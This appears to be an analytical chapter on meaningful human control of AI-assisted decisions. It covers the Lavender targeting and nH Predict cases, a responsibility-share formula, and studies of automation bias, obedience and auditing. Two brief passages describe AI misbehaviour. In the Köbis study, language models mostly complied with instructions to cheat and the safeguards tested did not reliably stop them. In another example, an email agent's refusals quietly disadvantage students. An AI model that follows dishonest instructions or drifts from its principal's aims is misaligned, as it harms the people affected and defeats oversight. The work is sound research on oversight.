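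Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worked out the tracking condition for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Traffic psychologists commonly divide driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring and operating the controls. On that model, a driver might count as in control merely because the car follows the general plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought this standard was too weak, because people could hold "very loose reins" over processes that they neither understand nor steer. They proposed placing reasons on a scale by how closely each bears on what the system does, from distant reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, to near ones, such as the intention to brake now.

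A system can handle each immediate decision well and still fail to follow a person's broader plan. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of a car that slows, merges and gives way perfectly but doesn't follow its driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. Their second example is an AI agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full diary or an unfamiliar name. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would object to that pattern, but she could read any single refusal and see nothing wrong.

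People who carry out AI-directed actions often have control only over the near reason. The reviewer can stop the payment on her screen or let it continue. The distant reason is that the office should support people who qualify, and her button gives her little control over whether it does. If the software wrongly singled out people who had recently moved house, she could work for months without finding out, because she never sees an address and the error shows only across many cases.

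Philosophers also disagree about whose reasons count. If the office manager bought the software to cut spending and doesn't care who goes without, the software serves his reasons very well. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this could be meaningful control, used badly. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, regardless of what the people in charge want. On his view, the manager's software is not under meaningful control.

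Veluwenkamp objects that if normative reasons are the same for everybody, as many consequentialists believe, showing that a system tracks them cannot show which person is responsible for the system. Baum and colleagues answer that many such reasons come with a role. The manager, for example, owes something to entitled claimants because he runs the office. The dispute probably makes little difference to an investigator, who would question the manager before the reviewer whether he controlled the software and used it badly or failed in his duty to bring it under control.

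### Five conditions for an individual

Testing one person's control requires more specific conditions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, as saying that whoever approves lethal force should have suitable training, suitable information and enough time to deliberate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Fischer and Ravizza treat coercive threats as an excuse, which adds the condition that the person could refuse without being punished. Together these conditions form a five-part test.

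| Condition | What to ask | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could a competent person have formed their own view in the time allowed? | Time stamps, quotas, a trial with trained staff and complete files |
| Information | Did the person see reasons for the recommendation, and have any source besides the system? | Copies of the screen, records of which files they opened |
| Competence | Did they know where the system tends to fail, and could they recognise such a failure? | Training material, error reports that reached staff |
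| Authority to refuse | Would a refusal have stopped the action? | Written powers, the outcome of earlier refusals |
| Freedom from penalty | Could they refuse without risking pay, rank or job? | Targets, appraisals, disciplinary records |

These tests should not be added up into a score, because failing just one can mean the person lacked meaningful control. Having half an hour instead of thirty seconds does not help someone who has no information to review. A nurse with the full file and as much time as she wants may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to act on it if she would lose her job for refusing.

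The conditions also come in degrees, and penalties are the hardest to judge. A supervisor's mild irritation does not take away anyone's control. Dismissal might, although most people would expect a soldier to accept dismissal rather than knowingly kill a civilian. Whether a penalty takes away control therefore depends on how severe it is compared with the harm that refusing would have prevented.

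Averages can mislead about time. A reviewer who averages thirty seconds may spend five on most cases and ten minutes on a few that worry her, which is a sensible way to work if she has some means of telling them apart. The time stamps for individual decisions show this and the hourly quota does not. A low number of refusals is ambiguous as well, since it may mean that the system was good or that refusing was pointless. (Why people defer even when they could refuse is a separate matter.)

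The reviewer has authority but not enough time or information, and she can't use whatever competence she has without a file to apply it to. We don't yet know whether the office would have penalised her for rejecting more. The courier could refuse, perhaps losing only a fee, but he doesn't have enough information either, and if he had refused, the people running the fraud could have hired someone else.

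### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, they said, the army gave general approval for officers to adopt its lists, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. The main check officers then made was whether the target was a man. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

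The army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently and confirm that it met the definitions in international law.

If the officers are right, the arrangement fails the test for meaningful control on both time and information. At twenty seconds per target, an officer would review 180 targets an hour, one and a half times the rate of the reviewer in the benefits office. The officers also said that nobody required them to study the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen a name. Because the armed groups' fighters are men, checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man.

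Because the error rate was known, an officer who approved these targets had been warned and cannot say that he thought the system infallible. But the rate applied to the list as a whole, so it gave him no way of telling which names were wrong. If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would have contained about 3,700 mistaken names, though the army did not attack everyone on it. The commanders who saw the result of the sample, accepted it and dropped the fuller check have a better claim to have had control. They understood what the system did and that the decision was theirs, as tracing requires. On the officers' account, then, there was no gap in responsibility among the commanders, whatever one concludes about the men who approved the targets.

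The officers also said their superiors pressed them for more targets. This pressure falls short of a penalty for refusing, so an investigator would want to know what happened to anyone who slowed down.

Six anonymous witnesses are too few to establish how a whole army worked. But the dispute is factual, and if analysts examined each target independently, records of which files they opened, and for how long, should show it.

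In February 2025 the Associated Press described an Israeli intelligence officer who caught a mistake by looking into a spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles. Its Arabic title meant "finals", and it was an examination list with the names of at least 1,000 school students. According to the officer, the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those profiles, and people on the list could have been wrongly flagged if he had not checked it. Although this is one officer's account of his own work, it suggests that access to the underlying material is more useful than an extra approval step, since a second officer who saw only the resulting recommendation would have found nothing odd.

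### nH Predict

The American health insurance case has a different weakness, which is that staff reportedly had little room to depart from the tool's forecast. The tool, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. It compares an older patient with records of earlier patients and forecasts how many days of nursing-home care the patient will need. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the forecast, and had later narrowed the margin to 1 per cent. If applied to a single patient with a 20-day forecast, a 1 per cent margin is less than five hours. STAT also reported that staff who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal.

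UnitedHealth said that it did not use the tool to decide coverage. It said that it used the forecast as a guide when informing families and care providers, and that coverage decisions followed the plan's terms and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

These employees were much better placed than the officers in the Lavender report. Many had clinical training, and they could read a patient's records and speak to the nursing home. They may well have had the time, information and competence to see that an 85-year-old with a broken hip needed another week. If STAT's account is right, they were not free to act on that judgment without penalty. They also lacked full authority, because company doctors issued the formal denials. Better explanations of the forecast would have changed little, because these employees already had grounds to disagree with it.

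The company's statement and STAT's report can both be true, because a forecast that is only a guide in the written procedure can still bind staff in practice if managers judge them by how closely they follow it. An employer who wants to show that a tool only advises should therefore provide its staff targets along with the procedure.

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the tool had a 90 per cent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that were overturned. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without ruling on whether the allegations were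 true.

### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

The five conditions call for judgement, and some engineers would like a number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer one. They measure causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to what a system does, which is separate from whether anyone should blame them. For a system that makes a recommendation and leaves the choice to a human, the formula is:

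**share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final outcome. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Douer and Meyer credit this remaining uncertainty to the human because the machine cannot account for it.

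Take a system that recommends action in half of all cases, and a reviewer who departs from its advice 2 per cent of the time, whichever way the advice goes. Action then follows in half the cases overall, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the only doubt is whether this is one of the 2 per cent:

H(Z | Y) = −(0.02 × log₂ 0.02) − (0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14

Her share is about 14 per cent. The same sum for other reviewers gives these results:

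| How often the reviewer departs from the advice | Share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 50%, by tossing a coin | 100% |
| 98% | 14% |
| Always | 0% |

The 72 per cent share measures how hard it is to predict the outcome from the machine's advice, not how many outcomes the reviewer changed. She changed one in five, but the share rises much faster than the rate at which she departs from the advice.

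The formula therefore has a serious flaw. It gives 100 per cent to a reviewer who ignores the case and tosses a coin, because her decisions have no connection with the machine's, even though she exercises no judgement. A reviewer who contradicts the machine every time gets zero, although she reverses every outcome. The formula is also unfair to diligent reviewers. Someone who studies every file and finds the machine right in 98 of 100 cases gets 14 per cent, the same as someone who means to approve everything but presses the wrong key twice.

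When Douer and Meyer apply the formula to weapons, they rule out the coin toss by assuming a rational operator who has a separate source of evidence, knows how good the machine is and combines that evidence with the machine's advice in the best way. When this operator departs from the advice, the departure reflects real knowledge. The reviewer has no separate source of evidence, so the assumption fails for her and a high figure would prove little. A low figure shows that the machine largely determined the outcomes, but not whether the person could have changed them.

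In Douer and Meyer's example, that ideal operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from harmless objects. If the two are equally good, the share lies between 40 and 60 per cent when both are skilled, and between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator already sees. In the model, the share is the same whether the human must approve each attack or may only veto it. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on leaving out time. In practice, a tired operator with 20 seconds to decide may well let an attack proceed that he would not have actively started. All these figures come from a model, not from observing people at work. Still, Douer and Meyer seem right that requiring a human "in the loop" does not guarantee that the human has much influence, and that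 it may expose that person to legal liability and self-blame for outcomes they hardly affected.

An investigator who applies the formula to office records should include claimants whom the system left alone. The reviewer's own queue contains only recommendations to stop payment, so the recommendation cannot help predict her decisions, and any mixture of approved and rejected recommendations would give her a score of 100 per cent. The investigator should also check whether she rejected the right recommendations. If the claimants whose payments she continued turn out to be entitled no more often than those whose payments she stopped, her rejections were little better than chance.

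### Whether limits fixed beforehand can be enough

The five conditions assume that somebody should consider each case. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, disagreed about autonomous weapons. NATO's targeting procedures require commanders to decide in advance what to attack, with which weapon and under what restrictions. Roorda argued that if commanders follow these procedures, the weapon will operate only where it can act as they intend, and no human needs to approve the final shot. If a commander sends the weapon somewhere unsuitable, responsibility traces back to that decision.

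Devitt argues for exercising control in advance, because a person cannot usefully supervise a swarm of machines, a cyber defence that reacts faster than anyone can think, or a submarine drone that does nothing of interest for weeks. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first study the system in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones, and would then authorise what it may do. Baum and colleagues make a related argument about AI agents in offices. A professor who had to approve every message would gain nothing by delegating her correspondence, but if she reviewed only the overall pattern, she would learn of any damage after it was done.

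The reviewer's job gives this view some support, because she approves every case individually yet protects almost nobody. An official who spent a month deciding which payments should be off limits to the software might do more good than she could in a year of reviewing cases.

Article 36 argued from the start that a human who sets the parameters of a mission clearly does not have sufficient control. It wrote that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely thought about the target and its surroundings. Asaro has also insisted that a human make a decision close to the moment of each attack.

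Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control something from far away and long before it happens, but they argue that following a procedure does not give a commander the understanding that tracing requires. Before using such a weapon, he would have to judge how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether his staff could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders can do all this at present, and an official rule requiring it will not make them able to.

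Another problem is that limits protect people only from harms that somebody foresaw, and the professor would probably not have written a rule about students who ask at short notice. Baum and colleagues reply that she should repeatedly inspect what the agent has done and revise its instructions. That helps the next student, but not the one who has already gone without supervision. When the harm is a death, revising the instructions afterwards is a poor defence, and Baum and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents should not be used until people can oversee them properly. Devitt's medical comparison is also weaker here, because a patient who writes a directive accepts the risk to their own body if it fits badly, whereas a commander's directive puts that risk on strangers.

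Limits set in advance therefore achieve more when the setting is predictable and someone can undo mistakes. A human has little to judge in the moment when a gun fires only at incoming missiles over open sea, but a great deal if the gun has the same freedom in a city. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest that designers state where a system should operate, as well as where it can. In the benefits office, a rule giving claimants a month to object before any payment stops would work even against errors that nobody foresaw.

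None of this gives the reviewer any control. If the limits are good, control belongs to the people who set them, and her approval only adds her name to the decision. If an office argues that the process was sound because it controlled the system through its settings, it can't fairly blame the reviewer on the grounds that she controlled the system through her approvals.

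## Measuring how far people defer to a machine

Suppose the benefits office now gives the reviewer each claimant's file, ten minutes to read it, and a promise that nobody will penalise her for pressing reject. She could then stop a wrongful decision, but she may still approve whatever the software recommends. Psychologists have spent about thirty years measuring how often people do that.

Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If the software judges entitlement better than the reviewer can, she will make fewer mistakes by following it than by trusting herself. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, therefore define automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite tendency, discarding good advice in favour of one's own judgement, is algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort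 the cases in which a person and a machine disagree into four outcomes:

| | The person switches to the machine's answer | The person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **The machine is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

The rate at which people follow a system lumps correct use together with automation bias, so a high rate alone proves neither.

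### Two errors and their causes

Psychologists divide the errors of automation bias into errors of commission (acting on a machine's wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing something because the machine did not flag it). The reviewer makes an error of commission if she follows advice to stop a payment when the file in front of her shows that the claimant is entitled to it. She makes an error of omission if the file shows that the office owes the claimant money and she overlooks this because no alert appeared.

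In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. They told the students that the gauges were always right and the aid nearly always. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time.

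Professional pilots did no better in a simulator study that the same group published in 1998. Every pilot who encountered a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, and many later remembered a confirming sign that had never appeared. Investigators should therefore be careful about trusting an operator's memory of having checked, even when it is sincere.

A heavy workload and a tool's good record both encourage these errors. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do three flight tasks at once, with automation handling one of them. People noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. People who had only the automation to watch caught nearly all the failures. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues quote, research on automation bias has consistently found that people make more errors with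 consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Improving a tool can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, even while the total number of mistakes falls.

Attention also fades when there is little to find. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar watching, and their detection rate dropped within the first half hour. People miss rare targets more often even when they aren't bored. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for a tool, they missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

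*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more as it becomes harder to confirm an output independently. Skitka and colleagues suggested that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other evidence, and *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, applies this suggestion to doctors.

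Disagreeing also takes more effort and carries more risk than agreeing. Approval may take one click, while rejection may require a written reason and a conversation with a supervisor. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the software bears the blame alone, but she can share it if she follows the software and it is wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe this motive as moral buffering, an often unconscious way of avoiding guilt by letting the machine decide. In most experiments, a volunteer who ignores the advice loses nothing, so deference could be greater at work than in the laboratory.

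### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best experiments because researchers can write cases with known answers. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound recommendations, and the rest received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

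*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for the quality of their reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 per cent. Opening the recommendations was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

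The average gap understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the others was about twice the average gap. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so some of the gap may be help that the flawed group never received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it, so they misled people as well as failing to help them.

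Experience gives people some protection against a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists, who rated 82.3 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, managed only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. The 30 per cent error rate in those 40 suggestions was artificial, and hospitals would probably notice a real product that failed so often.

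Errors like these also reach patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. This acceptance rate is much lower than in Dratsch's experiment, perhaps because a clinician can also examine the patient.

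### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments framed as drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants. Each participant saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its opinion was in fact random and disagreed with the participant's answer half the time.

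When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill at similar rates. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time even with a plain machine that answered through a text box.

In the second experiment, participants were right 65 per cent of the time at first, but only 41.3 per cent after the robot disagreed. They kept their first answer in about a third of disagreements. Giving in every time would have made them right about 35 per cent of the time, and tossing a coin 50 per cent.

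Whether this was irrational depends on what they could know. They never learned whether any answer was right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless. On average they rated it as more capable at the task than themselves, and those who switched had been less sure of their first answer than those who did not. Taking a second opinion when unsure is reasonable, but they were mistaken to assume without evidence that the robot was competent. People at work can make the same mistake about software if nobody tells them how past cases turned out.

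Horowitz and Kahn used an easier task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to be slightly averse to relying on it. Automation bias was greatest among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which slight knowledge of a subject makes people overconfident.

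Kahn and colleagues repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched only a little over half as often as the public, whether measured by the figures in the paper's text (6.5 against 11.6 per cent) or those in its tables (14 against 23 per cent). Sensibly, they switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an AI system or a human.

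Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to accept correction. In the study's practice rounds, they identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. The public sample also dated from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025.

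### When people ignore the machine

An experiment funded by the Australian Army found that on-screen labels imitating object-recognition software had no detectable effect. Dobos and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers by remote control. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which somebody appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera or phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong.

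*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds. After 54 cadets had ignored the labels, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear, so they blurred it for another 27. The labels still made no significant difference. In the blurred round, cadets decided correctly slightly more often with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with right ones (69.4 per cent), presumably by chance.

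These cadets needed help when the object was an oddly shaped camera. In the clear footage, their chance of a correct decision, as estimated with the researchers' statistical model, was about 94 per cent when somebody in military clothing carried a rifle, but 32 per cent when that person carried the camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve the cadets' decisions, and the cadets remained confident even when they were wrong. With a sample of 81, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it was unlikely to miss one as large as the effect in Holbrook's experiments.

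Several differences might explain the contrast. Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, while the cadets could watch the person and had plenty of time. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Dratsch's radiologists had started with ten correct suggestions in a row. Early experience with a system may therefore strongly affect how much people rely on it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human.

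Doctors also sometimes fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 American physicians access to a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the physicians with the model scored 76 per cent and the others 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points above the physicians who did not have it. Aversion does not explain all of that gap, because the researchers carefully worded the prompt when the model worked alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions and may never have seen its best answers.

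Ignoring a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. An investigator should not assume that a person who approved a machine's decision deferred to it, or that a person who overrode it thought harder.

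### How researchers measure the sense of agency

A person may follow a machine and still feel fully responsible, or decide alone and feel that it was not really their doing. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. Researchers can ask people to rate how responsible they felt, but people may give the answer that makes them look good.

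Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced it in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (2002). The experiment works like this:

1. A participant watches a fast clock hand and presses a key whenever they like.
2. A tone sounds a quarter of a second later.
3. The participant reports where the hand was when they pressed the key or, on other trials, when they heard the tone.
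4. The researchers compare these reports with reports from trials in which the press or the tone occurred alone.

People judged that a voluntary press happened slightly later than it did and that the tone after it happened slightly earlier, so the interval between them seemed about 60 milliseconds shorter than it was. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch, the interval seemed longer. In later experiments, researchers often just ask people to estimate the interval, and many take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

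Critics dispute that last step. Marc Buehner argued in 2012 that people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, and he found some binding even when a machine pressed the key. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) replayed people's own earlier key presses to them in virtual reality, and the perceived interval shrank about as much as when they acted. If watching has the same effect as acting, binding can't be a pure measure of authorship. Binding also often fails to match what people say about their own responsibility. Researchers can still use it to compare conditions in which everybody presses the same key and hears the same tone, but an investigator can't use it to determine whether a particular person felt responsible.

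### Acting under orders and with AI

In *Coercion changes the sense of agency in the human brain* (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues used the measure to study obedience. Women took part in pairs and swapped roles. One could earn a few pence by pressing a key that gave the other a painful electric shock or took money from her. Sometimes she chose freely, and sometimes an experimenter told her which key to press. Each press also produced a tone, and she estimated the delay between the press and the tone. When she acted under orders, her estimates were longer and her brain's response to the tone was weaker. Caspar and colleagues concluded that coercion reduces the sense of agency, so people who say "I was only following orders" may not simply be making excuses.

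This result does not excuse them, since a murderer could also feel no agency. It also comes from people who knew exactly what the key did. The courier was in almost the reverse situation, since he probably felt in full control of his errand but did not know its effect. No binding experiment has studied people who learn weeks later what their action was for.

Automation may have a similar effect to orders. Bruno Berberian and colleagues (2012) had people supervise a simulated aircraft and varied how much of the work the autopilot did. When the autopilot did more, people judged the delay between their action and its result to be longer and reported less control.

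Caspar later worked with Adriana Salatino and colleagues on *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Officer cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be at risk. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI that favoured attacking, and with a conservative AI that favoured restraint. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's advice shifted their decisions. They also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. But intentional binding was stronger in the morally difficult cases, as if the cadets felt more involved in the decisions that troubled them. This pattern would be hard to explain if binding and responsibility ratings measured the same feeling. The safest reading is that AI reduced the responsibility the cadets were willing to claim, whether or not it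 reduced the responsibility they felt as they pressed the key.

### Obedience to people and robots

Stanley Milgram's experiments are the best-known evidence that ordinary people will harm a stranger when told to. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another man stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but 26 of the men went on to the highest level, marked 450 volts. In a later version, the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants went that far.

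Critics have weakened the usual conclusion. Gina Perry and colleagues found in the archive that many participants had doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they identified with the scientific project, rather than because they blindly obeyed orders. People usually refused when the experimenter gave the bluntest command, that they had no choice but to go on. On this view, the reviewer would approve doubtful cases because she believes in catching fraud, and her managers' talk about fraud would influence her more than any command on the screen.

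A few experiments have put a robot in charge. Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) had people rename computer files for up to 80 minutes, a task designed to be dull enough to make them want to leave. When they tried to stop, either a small humanoid robot or a human told them to continue. Six of the 13 people with the robot stayed to the end, compared with 12 of the 14 with the human. In 2023 Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported a partial version of Milgram's procedure in which 90 per cent of participants pressed all ten switches when a robot directed them to, about the same share as with a human experimenter.

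These samples are tiny, and the apparent deference to a machine may be deference to the people who chose it. Both robots stood in a university laboratory, so participants may have obeyed the university and trusted it not to let anyone come to harm. The reviewer may likewise be deferring to the employer who gave her the software.

### Delegating dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, of people who give the instructions to a machine. In the basic task, participants rolled a die and earned more money for reporting a higher number. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow, and only 12 to 16 per cent when they set the machine a goal somewhere between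 accuracy and profit. Choosing a goal closer to profit let them benefit from a lie without telling it themselves or putting it into words.

Köbis and colleagues then compared how humans and language models follow instructions. Most people refused to cheat fully on someone else's behalf, though they would have earned more by complying. The models mostly complied, and the safeguards the researchers tried did not reliably prevent it.

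Lying about a die roll is trivial, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a serious fraud. The human refusals still matter for the courier, because a person who understands a dishonest instruction can act as a check on whoever gave it. If an agent divides the work so that nobody carrying it out understands the instruction, it removes that check without having to persuade anyone to do wrong.

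### Moral deskilling

Repeated deference might also cause what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through disuse. Ringquist and Thompson, two instructors at a US Army staff college, derive the idea from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act on it, by making decisions and reflecting on them. Ringquist and Thompson infer that deferring is also a habit that forms character, so an officer who accepts a system's recommendations for years may lose the ability to judge without it, even if every recommendation was good. They add that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools also lacks prudence.

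This is an argument, not a finding. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, makes a related case about strategic decisions, again on conceptual grounds. The nearest measurements concern technical skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Spotting growths also depends mainly on perception, and moral judgement may be more robust because people use it outside work too, as when a reviewer who confirms names all day has to decide whether to lend her brother money.

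If deskilling does happen, it complicates investigators' work, because longer experience with a system should teach a person more about its faults but may also leave them less able to act on that knowledge.

### Signs an auditor can look for

An approval rate means something only beside the system's error rate. The auditor can estimate the error rate by having qualified staff decide a random sample of cases from the full files without seeing the recommendations. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of its recommendations and the reviewer rejects a share *r*, then:

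**share of errors caught ≤ r / e**

Suppose the software is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and she rejects 0.5 per cent. Even if every rejection is justified, she catches only one error in twenty. The same approval rate of 99.5 per cent would be unremarkable if the software were wrong in only one case in 200.

This calculation can't measure omissions, because people the software never flagged don't appear in the reviewer's queue. The auditor needs a separate sample of those people.

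Review times can only show that somebody did not check. If reading a file takes at least three minutes, someone who approved it in twenty seconds did not read it, but someone who took ten minutes may have been doing something else. Useful patterns include review times that shrink over a shift, complicated cases that take no longer than simple ones, and approvals that come much faster than rejections. The times should come from system records rather than recollection, since even widely repeated figures can be contested. For example, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people reviewed Lavender's outputs in seconds are probably incorrect.

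The best direct measure copies the experiments. The reviewer records her own decision first, then sees the recommendation and may change her mind. The auditor counts how often she changes it when the two disagree, and how often the change was an improvement. If the decision is a number, such as days of nursing care, researchers use a measure called weight of advice:

**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

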